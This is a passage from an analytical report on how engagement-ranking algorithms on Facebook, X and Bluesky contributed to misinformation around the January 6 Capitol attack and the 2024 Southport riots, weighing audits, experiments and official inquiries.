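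The best outside evidence comes from González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, who worked with Meta on data covering about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. They traced the chain of reshares from each post that people reshared at least 100 times. About 114,000 of these began with a post that fact-checkers had rated false. The number of false chains fell almost to zero just before the election and rose again in late November, around the time Facebook began lifting its measures. Their average size changed as well:

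| Period | Emergency measures | Average reshares of a false post | Average reshares of any post |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to 8 October | Few | 770 | 951 |
| 9 October to 10 December | Many | 495 | 928 |
| 10 December to 1 January | Few | 572 | 885 |
| January | Many | 534 | 798 |

False chains shrank by 36% when the emergency measures began, while chains in general barely changed. The timing is consistent with the measures having an effect, but this was not a controlled test. The number of false chains had already been falling since July, before the measures began. The academics on the team asked Meta for more details of its interventions but did not get them. The measures also complicate the feed experiments that Meta ran with academics that fall, though researchers dispute by how much.

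Individual users started 89% of the false chains, which then passed from friend to friend. González-Bailón and colleagues attribute this partly to Facebook's ordinary penalties for repeat offenders, which applied to pages and groups but mostly not to individuals. Facebook had also policed group invitations less than other channels.

The measures may have worked on posts, but they did not stop the movement from forming. The first group gained its 360,000 members while the limit on invitations, the bans on recommending new and civic groups, and the demotion of incitement were in force. Lifting the measures could have mattered more in the last weeks before the attack, when posts about a particular day in Washington were spreading. Neither Haugen's criticism nor Facebook's defense can be checked, because the company did not keep the measures on for some users while lifting them for others.

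### Harm that no single post contained

Facebook judged posts, comments and groups one at a time and removed a group once it had collected enough violations, or "strikes". Most Stop the Steal posts broke no rule, because Facebook had no policy against falsely calling an election stolen. It had improvised when it removed the first group. Its software also struggled to classify groups less than two or three weeks old, and a group could gain hundreds of thousands of members in that time. Members of like-minded groups seldom reported one another. Before the election, Facebook had lowered the number of strikes needed to remove a group from five to three. One of its data scientists pointed out that if the software caught 1% of violations, a group with three strikes might have committed 300 violations.

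Nearly 43% of Stop the Steal groups contained at least five items that Facebook classed as violence or incitement, compared with 0.89% of civic groups overall. The researchers also identified the 6,450 people who used the movement's language most heavily, of whom 4,025 had interacted directly with one another. The users best placed to spread a message through this network posted 98% more violence and incitement than the comparison group. Membership overlapped heavily with militia groups and with the Proud Boys, a far-right organization that Facebook had banned in 2018.

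None of this is visible in a single post. "See you in Washington" is harmless from a tourist, but it means something else when thousands of people send it to one another in groups where others are discussing civil war. An engagement ranker evaluates posts one at a time, as the moderators did, so it misses the same pattern.

Facebook overlooked the problem partly by choice. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the civic integrity team, proposed a working group to study the flood of posts attacking the election's legitimacy. According to Chakrabarti, Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, replied that even studying it would "just create momentum and expectation for action". In addition, Facebook aimed its rules against coordinated campaigns at fake accounts, while most Stop the Steal administrators were real people using their own names.

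After the attack, Facebook tried treating a movement as a network. When members of banned groups moved in large numbers to groups for a proposed "Patriot Party", Facebook restricted those groups without waiting for strikes, and it also restricted the super-inviters. The Patriot Party never grew as large as Stop the Steal. The researchers credited their intervention, but they also noted that the new movement lacked Stop the Steal's celebrities.

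### Trump, television and organizers outside Facebook

The committee's staff concluded that recommendation algorithms were "only part of the problem" and that weak, inconsistent moderation had contributed more. They blamed Facebook's failure mainly on its fear of angering Republican politicians, and less on its pursuit of engagement. They had good evidence of that fear, including more than 30 cases in which the company's policy staff removed strikes for false information from political accounts. But they did not measure the effect of ranking, and some of their evidence points to commercial motives. In February 2021, weeks after the attack, Facebook's growth team "urgently" asked the company to end all the emergency limits on groups because the limits were slowing growth. Growth is a different objective from the one used to rank the feed, but it also rewards the company for ignoring what people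 are joining.

On 7 December, Facebook's security staff judged that the protests were losing momentum. On 19 December, Trump announced on Twitter a "big protest" in Washington on 6 January and added, "Be there, will be wild!" The committee's staff found that 6 January had not been a major target for protesters before the tweet. Within hours, users of a pro-Trump forum called TheDonald.win were discussing on the chat service Discord how to travel to Washington and bring guns into the city. Discord closed their server the same day. A former member of Twitter's safety team testified that the attack would not have been on the same scale without the tweet.

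A chronological feed would have shown that tweet to any of Trump's followers who looked soon after he sent it, and everyone else would have heard about it from the news. On Facebook, Trump wrote 47% of the posts that appeared in the daily top ten by views between 1 October and 6 January. His following would have given him an enormous audience under any ranking rule, but ranking could change its size. Twitter estimated that by mid-December, demoting posts and hashtags it had labeled as misleading had cut their views by about 80%.

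Cable television also repeated the claims of fraud. Brian Fishman, who ran Facebook's policy on dangerous organizations, told the committee's staff that people had been misled by television personalities, other websites and the president. He thought a ban on such claims would have silenced a large part of the American right.

Much of the practical organizing happened off Facebook. Kremer and her mother toured the country by bus, and their organization obtained the permit for the rally that preceded the attack. Users of TheDonald.win discussed building a gallows, and people shared maps of the tunnels under the Capitol on that site and other fringe sites. Fishman's team found that the Proud Boys and the Oath Keepers, a militia group, had difficulty coordinating on Facebook, although prosecutors quoted a Facebook message in which an Oath Keepers leader announced that the two groups would work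 together.

The people charged over the Capitol attack mostly read political falsehoods on Facebook rather than writing them. Together they belonged to more than 1,700 groups, and some belonged to hundreds each. Without a similar count for Trump supporters who stayed at home, this does not establish that the groups made anyone more likely to go.

One participant in the attack, the West Virginia local politician Eric Barber, told the committee's staff that his radicalization began when he noticed that angry, negative posts drew more engagement for his campaign. (The staff describe him as a state lawmaker.) This is one man's recollection after the attack, but it matches what Polish and Spanish parties had told Facebook's researchers in 2019, and it describes an influence that began well before the first Stop the Steal group.

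## X and the riots in England and Northern Ireland in 2024

In Southport, a seaside town in north-west England, a mob attacked a mosque about 32 hours after the murders that provoked the attack. By comparison, 18 days passed between Trump's tweet about Washington and his supporters' attack on the Capitol. The speed in Southport is a large part of the case against X's ranker, because a false story reached a very large audience before the police could say much about the suspect.

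### From the murders to the first riot

Shortly before noon on 29 July 2024, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana attacked a children's dance class with a knife, killing three girls and injuring ten other people. British law barred the police from naming him because of his age, and contempt of court rules limited what else they could say.

Soon after the news broke, an anti-immigrant X account called Europe Invasion posted that the suspect was "alleged to be a Muslim immigrant". The post went on to draw more than four million views. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, traced the invented name in ISD's *From rumours to riots* (2024). An X user had shared a screenshot from LinkedIn in which a man, who said two of his children had been at the class, called the attacker a migrant. The user added that he was "Ali al-Shakati", an asylum seeker who had come by boat the year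 before and was on an MI6 watch list. (MI6 is the wrong agency; MI5 handles terrorism inside Britain.)

Channel3 Now, an imitation news outlet, put the name in an article. Its X account had fewer than 3,500 followers, according to Hyphen's *Inside the far-right disinformation networks that fuelled the UK riots* (2024). End Wokeness, an account with 2.8 million followers, then repeated the name. The rumor spread widely partly because a large account copied a small one, which could also happen on a chronological feed.

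That evening the police said the suspect was originally from Cardiff, and within hours they changed this to "born in Cardiff". At 8:54 p.m. British time, an X user cited the police in a draft correction to a post, and the Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024) preserves the draft. Anyone who looked could therefore find a rebuttal of the boat story about nine hours after the murders. But the police did not declare the name false until around midday on 30 July, and by then X had listed it under "Trending in the UK". By 3 p.m. more than 18,000 accounts had between them mentioned the name over 30,000 times, though some were presumably questioning it.

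Calls to protest were also spreading. On 30 July, videos from a TikTok account created for the purpose drew tens of thousands of views, and people shared screenshots of them on Telegram, a messaging service. Serena Kennedy, the chief constable of Merseyside, described the events in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Her force had seen ten locations and three dates for protests in circulation. About 1,000 people came to a vigil in Southport that evening, and roughly 70 of them were plainly not there to mourn. Those 70 set off for the mosque at 7:40 p.m., and the violence began within seven minutes of their arrival. More than 50 police officers were reportedly injured that night.

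### The spread to other towns

Riots broke out in several other places the next day. In London between 500 and 1,000 people gathered in Whitehall under the slogan "Enough is Enough", and the police made 111 arrests. Around midnight Kennedy announced the charges against the suspect. She had wanted to say that he was not a Muslim, to help police forces elsewhere, but a local prosecutor argued against it for much of a 90-minute meeting. The national prosecution service agreed to her wording in an email that arrived too late for her to see it.

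His name soon became public, along with the fact that he came from Wales and had a Rwandan Christian background. According to RSIS's *From Disinformation to Violence*, the rioters then turned from Muslim targets to immigrants in general. Violence was widespread over the weekend of 2 to 4 August, and in two places crowds tried to burn hotels that housed refugees. The false identity can help explain the attack on the mosque, but it can't fully explain riots that continued after his real identity was public.

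The riots also generated material for more posts. Munk and Ahmad, who analyzed 40 journalistic and institutional sources, describe a loop in which false claims fuelled violence and then reappeared online as "proof". ISD's *Total system collapse* describes Telegram channels that tried to incite more attacks by sharing videos of Muslims or migrants allegedly attacking white people.

After that weekend, a list of immigration and refugee services to target circulated on Telegram. The Independent reported rumors of 100 protests in 41 of the 43 police areas of England and Wales, and shopkeepers boarded up their windows. In most places, only peaceful anti-racism demonstrators came. Almost everyone who followed the news must have heard about the rumored protests, so publicity alone was not enough to start a riot once the police were ready and courts were dealing with the earlier riots. By May 2025,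 police had made 1,840 arrests and charged 1,103 people, according to *Policing Took Action* (2025), a statement from the National Police Chiefs' Council.

### Amnesty's argument from the code

In August 2025 Amnesty International concluded that X's recommender had contributed to human rights harms during the riots. It drew on the ranking weights X published in March 2023, which rewarded conversation of any kind. The largest weight, 75, applied to the predicted chance that a viewer would reply and the author would respond. Apart from separate filters for posts that broke X's rules, Amnesty found nothing in the ranking code that assessed whether a post was false or dangerous before promoting it. A false claim that started arguments could therefore spread widely in the hours before moderators or officials responded. Amnesty cited the enormous reach of such claims after the Southport attack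 as a sign that this had happened. X did not reply to Amnesty's questions.

This is a convincing account of what the objective rewarded, but a weaker account of the last week of July 2024, because the weights were then 16 months old and X had not published any changes. Amnesty acknowledges this, and also that nobody outside X can reconstruct how it ranked posts during the riots without the trained model, the internal thresholds and the moderation systems.

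Amnesty also understates the penalties in the formula. It calls them mild, but a predicted report lowered a post's score 27 times as much as a predicted reply raised it. It also argues that the penalties depend on users reporting a post, usually after it has gone viral, but the ranker used predictions, so it could demote a post that nobody had yet reported.

Whether the penalty helped would depend on the viewer. People who already feared Muslim immigrants were unlikely to report the rumor, so the penalty would have had little effect on its ranking in their feeds. People likely to report it might never have seen it. The penalty could therefore have protected users from posts they disliked while still showing the rumor to the people most likely to believe it, with fewer skeptics to contradict it. This follows from the formula, but nobody has measured it.

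### What the view counts can establish

The reach figures come from several sources and measure different things.

| What was counted | Period | Estimated views |
|---|---|---|
| X posts speculating that the attacker was Muslim, a refugee, foreign or had come by boat | First 24 hours | 27 million |
| False or unfounded claims about the attacker on X | 29 July to 9 August | 155 million |
| The invented name, across social media | Not stated | 420,000 |
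| Tommy Robinson's posts on X | Two weeks after the attack | Over 580 million |

Marc Owen Jones, who researches disinformation, produced the first two estimates. If they are comparable, more than four fifths of the views came after the first day, and many must have come after the Southport riot was national news. Part of the reach was then a result of the violence. The figure for the invented name is clearly too low, since ISD found a single post containing it that had 1.4 million views by 31 July. (The press also reported a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion for the name, which comes from adding up follower counts and so counts the same people many times.)

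Robinson, a far-right activist whose real name is Stephen Yaxley-Lennon, had about 900,000 followers at the time. Amnesty examined 292 of his posts and reposts from 3 to 8 August and found that 15% had passed a million views by the last day. Amnesty took this as a sign that the algorithm had shown those posts to people who didn't follow him.

That is likely, but the numbers are less striking than they look. At the same rate of posting, he would have posted about 680 times in two weeks, so 580 million views would average roughly 850,000 per post, slightly fewer than he had followers. One person can also account for several views. Only some followers see any given post, so much of his audience probably came from elsewhere, but that includes people who found his posts through reposts, searches or visits to his profile. A better example is Lucy Connolly, who was later jailed for 31 months for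 a post calling for people to set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers. She had fewer than 9,000 followers at the time and the post got 310,000 views, though a few reposts by large accounts could have produced that many. Amnesty itself says that heavy use during a crisis and resharing may both have contributed to these totals.

Lopes Buarque (2026), in *The X factor*, tried to estimate the ranker's effect more directly. She and a colleague collected every post that two verified accounts made between 4 July and 4 August 2024. By comparing views with likes, shares and comments, she estimated that posts with images of racist conspiracy theories were amplified about 30% more than the rest. But the ranker may not be the cause of a high ratio of views to engagement. Some people may look at such an image and prefer not to be seen liking it, and others may arrive through links from outside X. The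 study also has no chronological feed as a baseline, and its two accounts can't represent the platform.

X could answer most of these questions from its own records. For each view of a false post, it would need to disclose whether the viewer found it through the ranked feed, the chronological feed, a search, a trending page or an outside link, and whether the viewer followed the author or someone who had reposted it. The times and rough locations of the views would show how many came before each riot and from the town where it happened. With the ranking weights, predictions and candidate posts from that week, investigators could also reorder the feeds by date, or without the paid boost, and measure how the false posts' positions changed.

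Reordering old feeds would still not account for the reposts and replies that a different feed would have prevented. To measure that effect, X would have needed a control group on a chronological feed that week, like the one Twitter once kept. None of this would show how many of the people who saw the rumor rioted because of it. Amnesty wants Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, to demand details of how the algorithm was configured at the time. Ofcom can do this, although it can't penalize X for its conduct in 2024.

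### Boosts, trending lists and other amplifiers

Several other features of X and TikTok spread the same material, and replacing the engagement objective would have left most of them in place.

X sold subscribers a boost that multiplied their posts' ranking scores by about four for their followers and two for everyone else. By mid-2024, subscribers needed only a display name, a picture, a confirmed phone number and some recent activity to qualify. The boost requires a ranked feed, since a chronological one has no scores to multiply, but the ranking doesn't have to optimize for engagement. A company could rank posts by accuracy and still sell the same advantage.

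A trending list is based on the number of posts about a topic, so people who repeated the false name to deny it may have helped keep it on the list. Twitter had such a list for years before it ranked its main feed. Platforms also made recommendations through search. ISD found that a search for "Southport" on X recommended the account of Laurence Fox, an actor turned activist who had called for the removal of Islam from Britain. TikTok was suggesting "Ali al-Shakati arrested in Southport" as a related search about nine hours after the police had rejected the name. TikTok later told Parliament that it removed the suggestion the evening it appeared and wished it had acted faster.

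The influencer Andrew Tate told his followers that the attacker was an undocumented migrant who had come by boat. He and Robinson could post on X only because the company had made a moderation decision to lift their bans after Elon Musk bought it in late 2022. Musk wrote "civil war is inevitable" under a video of the disorder on 4 or 5 August (Amnesty gives both dates). His post can't have caused the riots of the preceding days, and as the most followed person on X he would have had a vast audience however the feed was ranked. Amnesty argues that his replies also raised other people's posts in the ranking. The published weights have no term for who replied, so any such effect would have come through the trained model or the selection of candidate posts.

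X also pays some popular accounts. ISD argues that self-described news accounts therefore gain from sensational claims and lose nothing when the claims are false. The payments give authors a financial interest in getting the same reactions that the ranker predicts. X's own gain was probably small. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that ads around certain right-wing figures' posts could have earned the company £27,976 a day. X denied profiting from the unrest.

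Corrections on X came late or not at all. X relies on users to write corrections, called Community Notes, which appear only if people with differing political views approve them. *The Southport riots and Twitter's failure* (Ball, 2025) describes a study by the think tank Demos of posts for which users had drafted notes. Fewer than 5% of these posts ever displayed a note, and on the first day of rioting, notes took an average of 19 hours to appear. Posts containing misinformation whose notes never appeared drew 86 million views. Requiring agreement across political divides protects the system from partisans, but slows it when a subject is as divisive as this one was.

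### Telegram, local people and the far right

Official inquiries agree that online activity contributed to the riots but disagree about how important it was. Ofcom reported first. In *Letter from Dame Melanie Dawes to the Secretary of State*, its chief executive (Dawes, 2024) found a "clear connection" between online activity and the violence. Some messaging services hosted closed groups, in some cases with thousands of members, and some of these groups spread hatred and identified buildings to damage or burn. Dawes also cited evidence that some services had recommended and amplified illegal and harmful posts. Because companies had given Ofcom information in confidence, she did not name them or estimate how much the recommendations had contributed.

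Much of the planning took place on Telegram, which, like WhatsApp, shows messages in the order they arrive. ITV News' *Exclusive data shows 327% rise in far-right activity during summer riots* (2024) reports ISD data showing that messages in extremist Telegram groups rose by 87% in the first 48 hours and that far-right activity had risen by 327% by the tenth day. ISD's *Evidencing a rise in anti-Muslim and anti-migrant online hate* reports that hate against Muslims and migrants tripled across 55 British far-right channels. These channels were selected because they were far-right, so the increases can't be applied to Telegram as a whole. But they are good evidence that such hatred can grow quickly without engagement ranking, even if some of it began with posts from ranked feeds.

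ISD describes the organizers as a mix of formal groups and many unaffiliated individuals. The police first blamed the English Defence League, a far-right street movement. By February 2025, Kennedy was more cautious, saying there was "definitely an element of far right" to the Southport riot but that the calls to attend had also passed through other channels.

In *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder* (May 2025), HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found no conclusive evidence that any specific group or network had planned and coordinated the disorder. Those who took part mostly lived nearby and were incited mainly by disaffected individuals, influencers or groups. The summary in *Norfolk's Police and Crime Commissioner (PCC) response to inspections* (2025) lists poverty, austerity, migration policy and falling trust in the police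 among the main causes. The inspectorate still thought the speed and volume of online content had helped the disorder spread.

The Free Speech Union, which campaigns against restrictions on speech, emphasized another passage in the inspectorate's report. The passage quotes the Children's Commissioner, who concluded that conversations with people arrested did not support the view that online misinformation or racism was to blame. Rioters may not know what influenced them, or may not want to admit it, but their accounts are some of the only evidence from participants.

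Local tensions predated the riots. The University of Liverpool counts 253 protests outside hotels in 2022, twice as many as in 2021, and in early 2023 a protest outside a hotel in Knowsley, which is in Merseyside like Southport, turned into a riot. The Loop's *Radical movements' social media strategies go local* reports that residents organized many of the 2024 riots by posting maps, addresses and calls to violence. Neighbors needed little help from a recommender to find each other. Ranking is more likely to have mattered earlier, by making a crime in Southport feel urgent to people hundreds of miles away, although television and newspapers did this too.

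The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee made the strongest claim. Its report *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) cites "overwhelming evidence" that online activity, including amplification by recommendation algorithms, played a key part in the violence. The evidence for the role of online activity is much better than the evidence for the role of algorithms. The committee's own summary calls for more research into how far recommendation algorithms spread harm, which suggests that the evidence on algorithms is not overwhelming. One of its witnesses, Ravishaan Muthiah of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, compared X to a carrier pigeon that nobody would blame for the message. Unlike a pigeon, however, X's recommender selects which messages to deliver and to whom.

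A later event in the same county suggests how much the early police silence after the Southport attack mattered. In May 2025 a driver hit people at a football victory parade in Liverpool, and Merseyside Police quickly described the suspect as a 53-year-old white British man. *Community leaders can help curb false claims online after attacks in UK* reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute concluded this helped prevent unrest. X was still ranking its main feed at the time. But the speed of the police statement was not the only difference between the two cases. Three children had died in Southport, and people who wanted to blame immigrants could make little use of an attack by a white British driver.

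### The government's response

Britain passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, but its main duties were not yet in force during the riots. Baroness Jones, the minister responsible, told the committee that the Act would have made a "real" difference, because Ofcom could have insisted that companies take down illegal posts. The MPs replied that the Act would have made little difference to the misleading content, since most of it was legal. They wanted platforms to rank claims lower if fact-checkers had found them false, without deleting them.

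The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's and Ofcom's replies in October 2025. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) describes MPs renewing their calls for reform in May 2026 and the government resisting them.

Ofcom has taken a narrower approach. The day after Dawes's letter, it began work on a rule that would require platforms to have a crisis protocol. DIGIT describes the measure as concerning sudden increases in illegal content. The claim that the Southport attacker had come by boat would probably fall outside it, because a false statement about someone's immigration status is not in itself illegal.

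Disorder broke out in Belfast on 9 June 2026, and Ofcom sent an open letter the next day. In July, in reply to a request for records, Ofcom refused to confirm or deny that it had considered enforcement action over the disorder (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

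## What engagement ranking selects: audits of X and an experiment on Bluesky

Researchers cannot tell from view counts how much of the Southport rumor's reach came from X's ranker. In ordinary weeks, they can measure the ranker's effect more directly by comparing the posts it picks for people with those a chronological feed would have shown them. Twitter made the first large comparison of this kind on its own users. Outside researchers have since audited the platform without its help, and one team built its own rankers on Bluesky, a smaller network that allows custom feeds.

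### Twitter's comparison of political parties

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on the chronological feed, a group with nearly two million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022) compared this group with a sample of users on the ranked feed. It counted how many people in each group saw posts by legislators from seven countries between April and August 2020. A post counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

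Ranking gave all the major parties more reach than chronological order did. In six of the seven countries, the main party of the right gained more than the main party of the left. In Germany the difference was not significant. In Canada the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%, and in Britain the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, which counts against the belief that ranking favors political extremes. But among American news sources, partisan outlets generally gained more than neutral ones.

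The gap between parties did not appear when the researchers compared individual politicians. This is possible because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two members of a party each reach 100 people on chronological feeds, with no overlap, and 200 people on ranked feeds, a gain of 100% each. The party's total reach stays at 200 if the ranker shows both members to the same people, but doubles to 400 if it shows them to entirely different people. A party can therefore gain more than its rival even if the ranker treats their members' posts equally.

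The researchers did not identify the cause of the gap. They also sorted posts by author and news source, not by tone, so their audit does not show whether ranking favored anger.

### Anger in political posts

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, examined tone. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension recorded the first ten posts that Twitter's ranker had chosen for each person and covered the page so the person couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. The person then answered questions about all these posts in random order. Some took part more than once, producing 1,730 pairs of feeds. Because the same person judged both feeds on the same day, neither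 the day's news nor the person's politics can explain the differences.

A preprint of the study, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), gives the results for political posts as percentages.

| Political posts that | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility to the author's political opponents | 37% | 44% |
| Users wanted to see more posts like | 60% | 56% |
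| Users did not want to see more posts like | 16% | 22% |

The two feeds had about the same number of political posts, so Twitter's ranker mainly changed which ones people saw. Among all posts, the share expressing any anger rose from 18% to 26%.

Ranked posts also made people feel worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own. Readers reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make them happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankers partly on whether users come back.

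Users liked the ranked feed slightly better overall but liked its political posts less, so engagement was a worse proxy for their preferences about political posts than about other posts. They still wanted most of the political posts that the ranker chose.

With the ranker, people also still saw political posts from the other side. For left-leaning users, it doubled the share of political posts that leaned right, from 8% to 16%, while for right-leaning users the share that leaned left stayed at 21%.

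The chronological baseline accounts for some of the extra anger. News organizations post very often, so they take up much of a chronological feed. Posts by Reuters appeared 532 times in the participants' chronological feeds and only 14 times in their ranked feeds. News agencies usually write in a neutral tone, so any ranker that limited frequent posters would probably have made the feed angrier than the chronological one, even if it ignored engagement.

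Other features of the design could make the effect look too small. If authors have learned to write angrier posts because the ranker promotes such posts, those posts also appear in chronological feeds. People may also have followed some accounts because the ranker kept showing those accounts to them. A single-day comparison includes both long-term effects in its baseline.

### Which accounts gained visibility

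The largest change for any single account was Elon Musk's, and it had little to do with anger. His posts appeared 151 times in the chronological feeds and 1,387 times in the ranked feeds, where they made up roughly 8% of all posts. During the study, the news site Platformer reported that Twitter had changed its code to promote its owner's posts, which Musk denied. If the report was right, the audit measured the effect of the owner's intervention as well as that of an engagement objective.

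*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data by account. Only 188 of the participants leaned right, so the researchers matched them with 188 similar participants who leaned left, and judged each account's politics by which participants followed it. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feeds and left-leaning ones lost it, whether the participants seeing them were Democrats, Republicans or independents. Democrats saw right-leaning accounts about twice as often as expected from the accounts they followed.

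Efstratiou and colleagues then looked for traits that could explain the pattern. Among 2,667 accounts, those that posted more material likely to stir up conflict gained visibility. So did accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted since he bought the company, which reached an average of 1.5 more of the 376 participants. Businesses, government officials, and accounts that posted many links or a lot about politics lost visibility. After the researchers controlled for these traits, leaning right no longer made a difference, but left-leaning accounts still lost visibility, so the traits do not explain the whole partisan gap.

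Paying subscribers gained no more than unverified accounts, even though the code that Twitter published a month later boosted subscribers' scores. This supports Narayanan's warning against equating scores with reach.

These findings are correlations, and some of the traits are hard to separate. Musk mostly interacted with accounts that were already more provocative than average, and disproportionately with right-leaning ones. A language model labeled which posts were likely to stir up conflict, and its labels agreed only moderately with a researcher's on 200 posts. Still, the explanation fits how the ranker works, since conflict draws replies regardless of the author's politics. The pattern also appears in an experiment described by Nature Asia (2026), in which X's algorithmic feed showed more posts by conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets, and had some effect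 on users' political attitudes.

### Posts at odds with users' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's ranking with what people care about in general. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American X users about 19 values from a standard psychological scale, such as tradition, caring and the protection of nature. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts on each user's feeds, then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked feed.

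The researchers compared the order of each user's own values with the order in which X amplified them. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and −1 would mean they were reversed. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts by the accounts a user followed, so people generally follow accounts that share their values. It was −0.15 for the ranker's selection from those posts, so the ranker had a weak tendency to amplify posts at odds with a user's values. X favored posts that expressed tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and disfavored those that expressed caring and concern for all people.

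The correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues repeated the study and found −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The ranking therefore conflicts with people's values mainly among Democrats. Members of both parties thought X favored values closer to their own than it did.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People liked and reposted posts that fit their values, but their replies fit much less well, with a correlation of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. A Democrat who argues with a post might cause the ranker to show more like it, which would provoke more arguments. But only 6.8% of the 961 reactions they analyzed, or about 65, were replies, and they say the explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates the finding when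 it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since people liked and reposted posts that fit their values.

There are simpler explanations for the partisan difference. Republicans probably rate tradition more highly than Democrats do, so a ranker that favored posts about tradition for everyone would suit them better. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Epstein himself raised the possibility that X just has more right-wing content.

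Better support for the theory about replies came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Responding to the study, he wrote that predicted replies had been the largest reason people saw "ragebait", posts that provoke angry reactions, and that X had known angry replies led people to see more ragebait. In July 2026 the company multiplied the weight on a predicted reply by 15 if the post came from a friend, and according to Bier this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data for that figure, and he had an interest in describing the problem as solved. If he is even roughly right, one weight caused much of the problem, and X could correct it without giving up engagement ranking.

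### Ranking by what users say they want

If engagement is a poor guide to what people want from political posts, a platform could ask them instead. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed using the roughly 20 posts that each person had judged. A post scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent, and -1 if they didn't want more. The simulated feed showed each person their ten highest-scoring posts, with ties broken at random. Compared with Twitter's ranked feed, it had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan and hostile posts.

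But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and posts by the other side became rarer. Readers felt no better about their opponents than they did after reading the engagement-ranked posts.

Stated preference has a serious weakness as a ranking objective. Many people apparently want to see attacks on their opponents even when they stop to think about it. Asking viewers what they want also ignores harm to third parties, just as predicting their clicks does.

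Users wanted nearly two thirds of the posts, so a typical user had more wanted posts than the ten places available, and the rule's tie-break determined which ones appeared. When the researchers broke ties in favor of posts without hostility to political opponents, the feed became much less hostile than either the chronological or the engagement-ranked one, and it did not show users more posts from their own side. In this sample, the ranker could therefore reduce hostility without showing users posts they wanted less. A real platform has thousands of posts to choose from, and half of the posts here came from an engagement ranker, so the result might differ at full scale.

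The side effects may also depend on which groups are involved. Milli and colleagues contrast their findings with research on Facebook by Agan and others, which looked at race and religion instead of politics. In that research, engagement ranking increased the share of posts from a user's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Perhaps people stand by their political loyalties on reflection but are less comfortable with racial or religious ones. If so, ranking by stated preference might help in cases like Myanmar and Southport, where the targets were religious minorities, although preferring posts from one's own group is not the same as hating another.

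Ranking by stated preferences need not hurt a platform's business. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment that compared recommending what people actually choose with recommending what they would ideally choose. People were more likely to read articles recommended from their actual choices, and they enjoyed them more. But they felt that articles matching their ideal preferences were a better use of their time, and they were more willing to pay for a service that recommended these and to use it again. Milli and colleagues also cite a workshop of 18 experts on ranking at seven large platforms, who agreed that survey answers can improve user retention. However, users answer few surveys and produce engagement data constantly, so a model has far less survey data to learn from.

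Another approach is to ask users about their values rather than about individual posts. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave people controls to set how much each value counted in ranking their feeds. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-ranked ones. Epstein, who worked on both studies of values, told 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers.

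### Three feeds on Bluesky

Auditors of X have to study a ranker that the company controls and may change during the study. William Brady and colleagues avoided this by building their own rankers for an experiment published in *Nature* in 2026. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky and randomly assigned each of them one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third, which they called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

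Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), a second account from the same university, puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the higher figure may apply only to outrage. The researchers wrote the ranker, so neither favoritism toward a platform's owner nor an undisclosed code change can explain these increases. The results, from a different network and ranker, support the finding from Twitter that engagement ranking selects for anger.

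The engagement feed also led participants to overestimate how hostile their network was to the other party. The researchers had expected them to overestimate others' tolerance of toxic posts too, but participants underestimated it. Brady suggested to Kellogg Insight that people saw fights around toxic posts and concluded that others disapproved of the posts.

The diversified feed showed people less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed did, and gave them a more accurate idea of what others considered acceptable. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than the engagement feed's users did. The university reports these gains relative to the engagement feed, so they do not show that the diversified feed is better than a chronological one.

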